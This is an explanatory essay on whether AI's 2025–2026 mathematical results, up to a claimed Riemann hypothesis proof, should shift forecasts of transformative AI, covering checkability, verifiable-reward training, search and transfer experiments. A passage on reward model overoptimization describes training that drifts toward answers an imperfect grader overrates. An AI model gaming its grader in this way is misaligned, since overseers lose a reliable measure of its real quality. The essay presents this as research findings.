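# Whether AI's success in mathematics should change forecasts of transformative AI

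## What AI has achieved in mathematics and what it might be evidence for

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. No AI system has yet had an effect of that size, and forecasters disagree widely about when one will. They express their predictions as timelines, which are probability distributions over the date at which a stated level of AI arrives. For example, a forecaster might give a 20% chance that it arrives by 2035 and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050.

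These forecasters gained a new kind of evidence in 2025 and 2026, when AI systems went within sixteen months from solving contest problems for high-school students to proving the Riemann hypothesis, which had stood open since 1859. Research mathematics is among the hardest intellectual work, so some observers concluded that AI able to do every other kind of intellectual work must be close. Others concluded only that AI had become very good at mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, took both readings seriously. The proof might be a sign that AI far beyond human ability is near, or it might come from a skill that extends little beyond mathematics and coding, in which case the same models could still "struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast".

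### Terms

Forecasters predict different events. Some give dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Others give dates for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best people at such work. Both terms describe what a system can do, while transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world. AGI could exist for years before firms and governments reorganised enough for the economy to change. A forecaster can therefore expect AGI in 2032 and transformative AI in 2045 without contradiction, and comparing one person's AGI date with another's date for transformative AI is a mistake.

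A verifiable domain is a field in which people or machines can check an answer quickly, reliably and with little effort. Examples include formal proof and computer code that comes with tests. Work is messy when its goals are unclear, information is missing, feedback is slow or disputed, or it depends on people and the physical world. Examples include running a hospital ward and deciding which product a company should make next. Many jobs involve both kinds of work. A programmer can find out in seconds whether new code passes its tests, but may wait months to learn whether the customer wanted the program.

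Mathematics has an unusually strong form of checking in the proof assistant, software that mechanically checks every step of a proof written in its language. The best known is Lean. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that this is a far more stringent test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. A person still has to confirm that the theorem in the Lean file is the one mathematicians intended.

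### From arithmetic to the Riemann hypothesis

In 2023 chatbots often got long multiplications wrong, though a pocket calculator can do them. A year later Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had a system, AlphaProof, that could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for some of the world's best high-school students. A New York Times headline that summer read "Move over, mathematicians, here comes AlphaProof" (Avigad 2026, *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*).

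In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six Olympiad problems, which few mathematicians had expected so soon. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, the result did not necessarily mean that AI would get far in research, because Olympiad problems are hard puzzles whose setters already know the answers.

Research results followed anyway, though the first were small. Four mathematicians, two of them at Google DeepMind, spent several months of 2025 on 67 problems with AlphaEvolve, a system that writes computer programs, varies them and keeps those that give better solutions. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 problems, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the rest. In October Ernest Ryu of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), used ChatGPT to settle a question from 1983 about whether a widely used optimisation method always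 converges. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs with useful steps in them. "I had to play the role of the verifier," Ryu told Quanta Magazine. He fed the correct parts back to ChatGPT and had a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours of work.

AI was next applied to the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of them in the twentieth century. On 4 January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proved a tightened version of Erdős problem 728, and another AI tool, Aristotle, translated the proof into Lean. Earlier announcements had turned out to be cases where a model found a solution already in the literature. But according to The Decoder, the UCLA mathematician Terence Tao judged that the model had solved this problem "more or less autonomously". A second success, on problem 281, came the same month. Such successes are rare. The Decoder reported that only one to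 two percent of the attempts in a database on Erdős problems had succeeded, mostly on the easier problems, and Tao warned that failures rarely get published.

In February, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants one week to answer ten research-level questions with their models. Mathematicians had picked the questions because they were unlikely to be in any training data. The models answered more than half, with varying amounts of human help.

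A much more significant result came on 20 May. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. An internal OpenAI model found an infinite family of arrangements that improve on them by a polynomial factor, meaning the advantage grows like a power of the number of points. External mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI stressed that the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model.

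**Navier–Stokes.** The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made them the subject of one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The problem is to determine whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, where speeds grow without bound in finite time. The official formulation has four variants. Proving A or B would show that flows stay smooth, and proving C or D would show that they can break down.

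OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, settled variants C and D by showing that a smooth outside force can produce a singularity in a fluid initially at rest while the energy stays finite. OpenAI's staff had assigned the problem's variants to separate groups of AI agents, all running on an unreleased model. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier question, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents over from other Millennium problems, gave them that solution, and passed the most useful findings between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the start. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it the most important proof that an AI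 model had reached, by a significant margin.

The model's share of the credit is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year with AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours of their success. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, sets out both accounts. Buckmaster asked whether the model was trained on the pair's Codex sessions and got no answer. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release, but says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

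Famous successes, including the hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI released at once in October, don't give a success rate, because that requires a set of problems fixed in advance. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, used 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, which Bloom picked from 652 for their interest and difficulty. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, working alone on a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). The Navier–Stokes effort used a stronger model and a much larger budget. Its agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (fragments of words) on that problem, which would cost about $6.5 million at the public price Willison used for GPT-6 Astra. So by the autumn AI could solve some of the hardest open problems at great expense, but it failed at most of a list of lesser ones on a small budget.

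**The Riemann hypothesis.** Prime numbers thin out irregularly as numbers get larger. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected their pattern to a function of complex numbers, the zeta function, and conjectured that all its zeros, apart from one well-understood family, lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of a generalised form of the hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. On the same day Alpöge and Buckmaster released a Navier–Stokes singularity that needs no outside force, a stronger result than OpenAI's.

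The Riemann proof came as 17 million lines of Lean and no paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge had guided Claude through months of repeated work. The verdict took a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds:

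- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent programs had confirmed that the theorem in the code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

Only the first of these requires mathematical judgement. Software did the rest, working with an argument that no person had yet understood. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked this result the least "digested" of that day's three and expected that digesting it would take some time.

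**VP ≠ VNP.** Three days later Anthropic, and then OpenAI within hours, released proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both combine the products formed by multiplying one entry from each row and column, in every possible way. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant subtracts half of them. The subtractions allow so much cancellation that a computer can find the determinant of an n-by-n table with a number of additions and multiplications that is polynomial in n, meaning at most some fixed power of n. Valiant conjectured that the permanent cannot be computed in polynomially many of these operations.

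According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least exp(c·(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c, and OpenAI's proof gives a bound of the same form with exponent 5/4. No polynomial number of operations is therefore enough, because n^k equals exp(k·log n) and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k·log n for any fixed k. These lower bounds are still far below the roughly 2^n operations that the best known method takes. Complexity theorists had long regarded the conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, the central open question of their field. Both proofs come with Lean versions.

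### What the results have in common

The problems became far harder between the multiplications of 2023 and the Riemann hypothesis, but the kind of task hardly changed. In each case, someone had already stated the question with little ambiguity, and it was already clear that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving. Answers were either right or wrong, or scored numerically in AlphaEvolve's case, and someone other than the model could check them.

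Mathematicians do a lot besides answering such questions. In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, Kasirzadeh (2026) contrasts a "checklist model", in which the subject advances by solving a list of major problems, with a view of mathematics as open-ended and tied to human purposes. Avigad likewise objects to reducing AI for mathematics to proving theorems. Choosing what to study and explaining why a result matters are closer to messy work, and the 2026 record contains much less about them.

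The theorems themselves also do little to transform an economy. Tao (2026) wrote five days before OpenAI's announcement that the Navier–Stokes question is not important for its direct physical application, since engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience what their fluid simulations can and cannot do. The results matter for timelines mainly as evidence of what else AI can do or will soon be able to do.

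### Two hypotheses

The *general-improvement hypothesis* is that the same general improvements in AI models drive progress in both mathematics and messy work. Models are getting better at keeping a long argument consistent, noticing their own errors and abandoning approaches that aren't working, and these abilities are as useful to a lawyer or a manager as to a mathematician. The gains appear earlier and more clearly in mathematics. If this is right, progress on messy work should follow progress in mathematics without a long delay.

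The *checkability hypothesis* is that AI is advancing in mathematics mainly because mathematical answers can be checked. Developers can train a model on millions of problems and reinforce whatever passes the check. Users can run thousands of agents, even if most fail, and keep an argument that passes. Neither is possible where feedback takes a year or where experts dispute what counts as success. If the hypothesis is right, the gap between AI's performance in mathematics and its performance in messy work should stay wide or widen.

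The chronology includes evidence for both hypotheses. A general-purpose model found the unit-distance arrangements, as one would expect under the general-improvement hypothesis. The Riemann proof seems to support the same hypothesis, if Tao was right about what it would require. In a March interview that Williams quotes, he said that mathematicians prize the problem partly because solving it should take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. But a general-purpose model can still owe most of its mathematical skill to training on checkable problems. Ryu's experience with ChatGPT fits the checkability hypothesis well, because the model supplied many flawed attempts and progress depended on someone who could tell the good steps from the bad. Both hypotheses may be partly right, with some of the gains in mathematics carrying over to other fields and some not.

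### How evidence should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should change a probability. Its simplest version uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

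The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the rival claim is true.

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, and AI then proves a famous theorem. The forecaster judges that such a proof had a 60% chance of appearing by now if transformative AI is that close, and a 30% chance if it is further off. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 2:4 and the probability rises to 33%. If the forecaster instead judged that the proof had a 60% chance in either case, the ratio would be 1 and the forecast would stay at 20%.

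An impressive result should change a forecast only if it was more likely under one of the rival hypotheses than under another. If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 had only a 2% chance under each, the forecast would still stay at 20%, even though the proof would astonish the forecaster. This is easy to forget, because most forecasters had given such a proof low odds, and a large surprise feels like strong evidence.

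By the same rule, anyone who raises a forecast because AI proved a theorem should have been ready to lower it if AI had failed. If no proof had appeared, the forecaster with the 60% and 30% estimates would have had to multiply the odds by 40/70, and the 20% forecast would have fallen to 12.5%.

The two hypotheses matter to timelines because they imply different likelihood ratios. If mathematics and messy work improve together, AI is much more likely to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 if transformative AI is near than if it is decades away, so the ratio is well above 1. If checkability explains most of the success, the proof is about as likely in either case, and the ratio is close to 1. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of superintelligence, wrote after Alpöge's announcement that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary for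 dangerously advanced AI" (quoted by Williams). Canaries were reliable because they collapsed when there was gas and seldom collapsed otherwise. It is doubtful whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be similarly rare when dangerously advanced AI is not near.

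## Why mathematics may be unusually easy for AI to improve at

The checkability hypothesis depends on using a checker both to train a model and to search through its answers. Mathematics also has some smaller advantages over most paid work. Its problems come fully stated, failed attempts do little harm, and the public hears mainly about successes.

### Training with a checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is training in which a model tries many answers and an algorithm reinforces those that an automatic check accepts. It starts from a model that has already learned to predict text. One round goes like this:

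1. The developers take a problem from a large collection. For a contest problem they need the correct final answer, and for a formal theorem only its statement in Lean.
2. The model writes a group of separate attempts, say 16, each with its full reasoning.
3. A program gives an attempt 1 point if the final answer matches or Lean accepts the proof, and 0 points otherwise.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that attempts above the group's average become more probable and attempts below it less probable.

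Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need many problems that the model solves only some of the time, and mathematics has problems at every level from school exercises to open conjectures.

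AI models can improve at mathematics without being shown how to solve the problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that was rewarded only for correct final answers and for following a fixed response format. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the share of problems it solved in a single attempt rose from about 16% to more than 70%. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trained in a similar way on formal mathematics, trying to prove or disprove millions of statements in Lean and learning from the proofs that Lean accepted.

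The AI researcher Jason Wei claims more generally, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that make a task suitable for this training. Formal proof has the first four and can work around the lack of the fifth, while an ordinary business decision has few of them.

| Property | A proof in Lean | A company's choice of its next product |
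|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees on what a good solution is | Lean accepts the proof or rejects it | Managers may still disagree years later |
| Checking takes seconds | Often true, though very long proofs take hours | Sales figures take months |
| Many checks can run at once | Thousands of computers can each check a different proof | The company can launch only a few products |
| The score closely follows quality | Errors are extremely rare | Sales also depend on rivals, prices and luck |
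| Solutions can be ranked | A proof only passes or fails, but the share of attempts that pass gives a graded score | Sales can be ranked |

Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. This is better evidence that checkable tasks are easy to train on than that other tasks are hard, because researchers prefer benchmarks they can grade. Wei himself points out that nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties. The record therefore contains many successes on checkable tasks but few serious attempts to train on other tasks.

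Easy checking isn't sufficient for improvement either. Anyone can test a guessed password instantly, but a model that never guesses right gets no reward to learn from. This case doesn't contradict Wei's law only because the law is limited to tasks that are "possible to solve", and nobody can tell in advance which open problems those are.

A model doesn't need a checker for the problems it eventually works on, as long as it had one in training. The essay *rethinking verifiability* separates tasks that come with their own test, such as a program with test cases, from tasks where developers have a set of related problems with known answers. The second situation is common outside mathematics. For example, a bank knows which borrowers repaid thousands of old loans, so it could train a model on those records and use it on new applicants. But the bank can't check a new decision at the time it is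 made, which matters for the second mechanism.

### Searching with a checker

Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of proving a certain theorem in one attempt. A user who runs it once will almost certainly fail. A user who runs it 500 times and has a perfect checker fails only if every attempt fails. If the attempts are independent, the chance of success is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993,

or 99.3%. Without a checker, the user has 500 arguments of which about five are correct, and no way to tell which. Picking one at random gives the same 1% as a single attempt.

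When few attempts are correct, a checker must almost never accept a wrong one. Suppose about five of 500 attempted proofs are correct, and the checker accepts all of those plus 1% of the wrong ones. It would pass about five wrong proofs, so an accepted proof would be right only half the time. If it accepted 10% of the wrong ones, about 50 would get through, and an accepted proof would be right about one time in eleven. Even a 10% false acceptance rate would be good for a human reviewer of business plans or legal strategies, whereas Lean's false acceptances are rare enough to ignore.

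The calculation also optimistically assumes that the attempts are independent. A model with an average success rate of 1% across a list of problems might have a 1% chance on each, or it might always solve one problem in a hundred and never solve the rest. In the second case, 500 attempts at each problem would solve no more than a single attempt at each.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2024) measured how much repeated attempts help in practice. A model tried to fix real software bugs, and the projects' own tests checked its fixes. It solved 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. If every attempt had an independent 15.9% chance of success, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Models also answered mathematics word problems up to 10,000 times each, and at least one answer was correct for more than 95% of the problems.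 But when the researchers had to choose an answer without a checker, by taking the most common one or asking another model to score them, the gains levelled off after a few hundred attempts.

Wei's main example of such a search is AlphaEvolve, which looks for better programs through what he calls a clever form of guess-and-check. Developers ordinarily worry that a system fitted to one problem will do badly on the next, but this doesn't matter for an unsolved problem, where one solution is enough. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians who tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, told Quanta Magazine that an expert working for a few months might have matched any one of the results. His team got comparable results in a day or two in fields where it had no expertise.

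Search doesn't fully explain AI's success in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of new results. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that a single prompt to a single AI agent had produced most of them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. An agent can try and discard many ideas in three hours, but this is far less search than in the Navier–Stokes effort, which used 10,000 agents. The results must owe much more to what the model learned in training than to the number of attempts.

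### Complete problems and cheap failures

The statement of a mathematical problem usually contains all the information needed to solve it. The unit-distance problem fits in a sentence, which gives a model as much information about the goal as Erdős had. A consultant given an equally short request has to find out what the client really wants, which figures to trust and who might block the plan. Much of that information isn't written down, and people work out some of it only when asked.

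Mathematics also doesn't require waiting for anything in the physical world. Wei considers speed of iteration critical and thinks it is why digital technology has advanced so much faster than physical technology. His example of slow iteration is a novel diet, which takes seconds to propose but years to test on a population, and more computing power would hardly shorten the test.

Failed proofs do no harm, so a prover that succeeds once in ten attempts is extremely useful, whereas a surgeon or an air-traffic controller with that success rate would be a catastrophe. Failed proofs are also cheap. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the computing cost of an average October result at very roughly $100 to $1,000. Even amateurs can afford to try. In the spring of 2026, one solved an Erdős problem with only a subscription to GPT-5.4 Pro, according to *Solving maths won't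 solve intelligence*.

### The 722 manuscripts

Cheap failures are also easy to leave out of an announcement. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published "a selection of ten results" on long-standing problems and said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. In September theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get the ten, which would make the success rate 2%. The figure is hearsay, but it shows how much the significance of the ten results depends on the number of problems tried, which is missing from the announcement.

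On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts reporting progress on 372 open problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model made progress on about 9% of them. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. Using a ranking made by AI models, they estimate that 90 of the problems are among the 500 most important open ones in mathematics.

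OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two relied. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics. At that point 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Lean rejects any step with the wrong sign, but readers of the remaining results still depended on human checking, which is slow and fallible and which most professions have to use for all their work.

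Other tests with a fixed set of problems give very different success rates. The second round of First Proof, in June, had ten more questions, and the best model answered six or seven, according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the Erdős problems on the list that Adamczewski and Bloom used. The testers chose different problems, models and budgets, so none of these figures is a general success rate for AI in mathematics.

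Solving 9% of problems counts as a success in mathematics partly because nobody needed any particular one of the 4,000 solved. OpenAI could publish the 372 solutions and set aside the other 3,600 or so problems. A firm that uses AI to run its payroll can't do the same, because it needs every payslip to be correct. Selecting the solved problems is also a kind of search, over problems instead of attempts, and it makes a list of famous theorems look like stronger evidence of reliable ability than it is.

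The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the model's architecture, training or failure rate. The number of attempted problems gives a partial indication of the failure rate, but the architecture and training remain undisclosed. Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Marcus concluded that the system might be a legitimate step toward AGI, or might only exploit Lean and artificial training data "in a verifiable domain with no generality whatsoever". These two possibilities are stronger versions of the general-improvement and checkability hypotheses, and the release doesn't rule out either.

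### Uneven progress inside mathematics

If checkability drives progress, AI should also be strong in the parts of mathematics where work can be checked and weak in the parts where it can't. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (23 August 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes the subject as a series of activities that machines have been taking over one by one. Eminent mathematicians once spent about half their working lives on numerical calculation, which computers now do. Over the past 40 years, programs such as Mathematica have taken over most of the manipulation of formulas. Proof is next. Ord considers asking the right questions and opening new fields to be deeper activities than proof.

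He argues that there are too many possible questions to search through one by one. The mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal page outnumber the particles in the observable universe. A machine that went through them in turn, and could prove any true one in a microsecond, would not reach the unit-distance problem before the stars burned out. Being able to judge whether a question is interesting wouldn't be enough, because there isn't time to look at them all. Mathematicians somehow arrive at good questions while considering hardly any of the bad ones.

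Ord also measures how much of a theorem is already in the question. A yes-or-no question contains as much information as the statement it asks about, minus one bit for the answer. If a conjecture takes 200 bits to write down, whoever poses it has supplied 199 of them. This measures the length of the statement, not the effort of searching for a proof, which for the Riemann hypothesis has been immense. But it still shows that a model given a well-known conjecture starts with a lot of help.

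New fields are rarer, and Ord considers them more important. The ancient Greeks could have invented probability theory, but nobody had the concepts to state its questions until the seventeenth century. Euclid could have learned the key ideas of curved and higher-dimensional geometry in an afternoon from drawings in the sand, but they took another two thousand years to appear.

Ord finds "very little evidence either way" on whether AI can do either of these things. There are no good benchmarks for asking questions, and for the same reason there is no verifiable reward for training the skill. A model could still have learned it from reading mathematics or from learning to prove theorems. Mathematics is a good place to compare the two hypotheses because models learn about proving theorems and choosing questions from the same books and papers, but only proofs can be checked automatically. If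 models that prove great theorems turned out to be poor at choosing questions, that would be hard to explain by anything except the missing check, whereas success at both would make the checkability hypothesis much less plausible. Nobody has yet made this comparison well enough to settle the matter.

Terence Tao similarly split problem solving into stages in a lecture summarised in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). He judged AI to be fairly good at the first stage, producing and verifying a proof. He chose to discuss problem solving because AI had affected it most.

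Proving a deep theorem may require new concepts, though Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has called mathematics especially easy for AI because it is "a closed system with rules", like chess or Go. *An Interactive Reading*, a guide to an essay by the mathematician David Bessis, describes Bessis's disagreement. On this account, rewarding people for proving theorems also produced new concepts for centuries, because nobody could settle a big conjecture without a real conceptual innovation. Bessis asks what happens if proofs no longer require such innovation. Inferring great conceptual originality from an AI proof of a famous conjecture relies on a rule that held for human mathematicians but may not hold for machines that can combine existing methods for as long as they have power.

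One of the October manuscripts suggests how much combining existing methods can achieve. It proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a thin, narrowing region. Alpöge's proof of the full Riemann hypothesis superseded the result in November, but Frank Calegari, a number theorist quoted by Leech and colleagues, wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. The manuscript contains a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but its stated contribution is making two existing methods of comparison compatible. If such combinations can produce results like this, a lack of new concepts limits AI less than it might seem to.

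Progress on elliptic curves has been more lopsided. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and its rank measures how rich its supply of solutions in fractions is. Mathematicians had searched for high-rank curves for years when Claude beat the record in days, Bischoff reported in September in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. The record rose from at least 29 in August to at least 32 in November, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026). The searches used a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Anyone can check that a given curve beats the record, so the task is ideal for search. But it is still unknown whether ranks have an upper limit, and no list of examples can answer that question.

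However, past judgements about what AI can't do in mathematics have come to look wrong. In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet at three-to-one odds that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own that matched the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to human experts'. Early in 2026, in *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, he wrote that he expected to lose. Ord allows that AI may also reach question-asking and new fields very quickly.

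### Replies to the case

The main objection is that developers no longer need an automatic checker. They can have a model grade answers using a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. For a medical question, the rubric might give three points for telling the patient to seek urgent care, one for asking about other medicines, and minus two for naming a wrong dose. The grading model decides which criteria an answer meets. The weighted total becomes the reward, and the rest of the training stays the same.

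Experimental results support this reply. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model this way on medical and scientific questions. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, it scored up to about 30% better, in relative terms, than a model trained with a grader that gave each answer only an overall mark. But HealthBench also uses a model to grade answers against a rubric, so the experiment shows that rubric training improves rubric scores, but not whether patients would be better off.

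Training against an imperfect grader can also make answers worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one model as the true standard of quality and trained a second to imitate it. They then optimised answers to score well on the second model. The first model's scores rose initially and then fell, even as the second model's kept rising, because the optimisation had begun to favour answers that the second model overrated. When the second model was larger and trained on more data, answers could be optimised further before their quality fell. Rubrics and model graders therefore extend this kind of training to tasks without a clear standard of correctness, but they allow less useful training before answers start to get worse. Lean has no comparable weakness, except when theorems are badly stated.

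A related reply is that a lot of valuable work has parts that a machine can check, even if the whole is messy. For example, a machine can check that accounts balance, that citations exist and that a delivery schedule doesn't put one lorry in two places at once. Wei notes that preparation can make a task easier to check, as when programmers write test cases. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents will soon come with a list of properties that several AI models have confirmed, such as accurate facts and consistent logic, and that this practice will spread from mathematics and programming to all knowledge work. *rethinking verifiability* adds that an agent can invent checks for parts of a problem while it works on it. There are good results for software, including the bug fixes in *Large Language Monkeys*, but for most other professions this is still an argument without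 comparable results. The argument is strongest where the checkable parts make up most of the job, and some people think AI research is such a case.

The last reply is that the systems are now general models. AlphaProof could only do mathematics, so its success was little evidence of whether AI could do legal work. By contrast, OpenAI describes the model behind the October release as an internal frontier model, says it wants to evaluate it on other sciences, and is working towards releasing it to scientists. Training on checkable problems may give such a model the broad skills that the general-improvement hypothesis describes.

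The case for treating mathematics as special would be weakened most if the skills models learn from mathematics carried over to other fields. Even if mathematics is unusually easy to train on, progress in it would then lead to progress elsewhere. How much skill carries over is an open question, which researchers can answer only by training models on mathematics and testing them on something else.

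## Whether mathematical ability comes together with other abilities

In 2025 two groups of researchers trained small models on single subjects, including mathematics, and tested them on others. Experiments like these can show that training in one subject causes improvement in another, because the researchers change only the training. Test scores also show that models good at mathematics tend to be good at other subjects, but this is weaker evidence because the developers may have trained those models on all of those subjects.

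### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, started with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. They trained copies of it on about 47,000 mathematics problems and nothing else, using two methods:

- **Imitation.** A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote out solutions, and the researchers kept those with the correct final answer. One copy then learned to reproduce these solutions token by token.
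- **Reinforcement learning.** Another copy learned from its own attempts, with a reward for each correct final answer.

The researchers then gave the copies twelve tests in three groups. These are the average scores, in percent:

| Tests | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, programming, planning, medical questions) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
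| Non-reasoning (conversation, common sense, following instructions, spotting invented facts) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning in the middle row, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.

Both copies became much better at mathematics. Reinforcement learning also raised the average score in the other two groups, but imitation cut the average non-reasoning score by more than half.

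Reinforcement learning improved some scores much more than others. The science score rose from 42.6% to 57.7% and the programming score from 29.7% to 40.6%, but the gain was under three points on medical questions and under one on following instructions. The planning score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, but the imitation copy's rose to 68.6% while its programming and medical scores fell. Both planning gains probably have a simpler explanation than a new ability to plan. A base model can fail a test just by not giving its answer in the required form, and either kind of training could fix that.

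The planning test strongly affects the paper's measure of transfer. Huan and colleagues divide the average relative gain on a group of tests by the average relative gain in mathematics, and multiply by 100. A value of 100 means the model improved as much on those tests as in mathematics, and a negative value means it got worse on them. For other reasoning, the reinforcement-learning copy scores about 80, but only about 15 without the planning test. Training on mathematics therefore helped in other subjects, most of all in science and programming, but much less than it helped in mathematics.

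Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 reasoning models that other developers had released. In most of those that were good at mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other fields. Gains carried over better in models trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained by imitation, whatever their size or design. The models also differed in many other ways, so the experiment with identical copies is better evidence about the training method.

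### Why the training method matters

A model that learns by imitating another model's worked solutions has to copy everything in them, including the other model's verbal habits. In reinforcement learning, the model starts from its own attempts, some of which already succeed. Training only has to make the successful ones more likely, which may take small changes at a few points in the reasoning.

One test question asked for an email telling a boss that the writer is quitting. Huan and colleagues compared each copy's answer, token by token, with what the original model would have been most likely to produce at that point. The reinforcement-learning copy's answer differed at 14 tokens, and the imitation copy's at 158. Many of the 158 were words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which are useful when checking a calculation but not in a resignation email.

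The researchers measured the same effect across whole tests with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign identical probabilities to every next token and grows as their predictions differ. On the instruction-following test, the divergence from the original model was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 for a second copy trained by imitation, which had learned from solutions without long reasoning.

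The size of the shift that training caused in the models' internal activity can't by itself explain the damage. Huan and colleagues found that on non-reasoning tests, the shift was almost the same for the reinforcement-learning copy (36.9) as for the copy that imitated long reasoning (38.2), but the copies' average scores were 53.2% and 21.1%.

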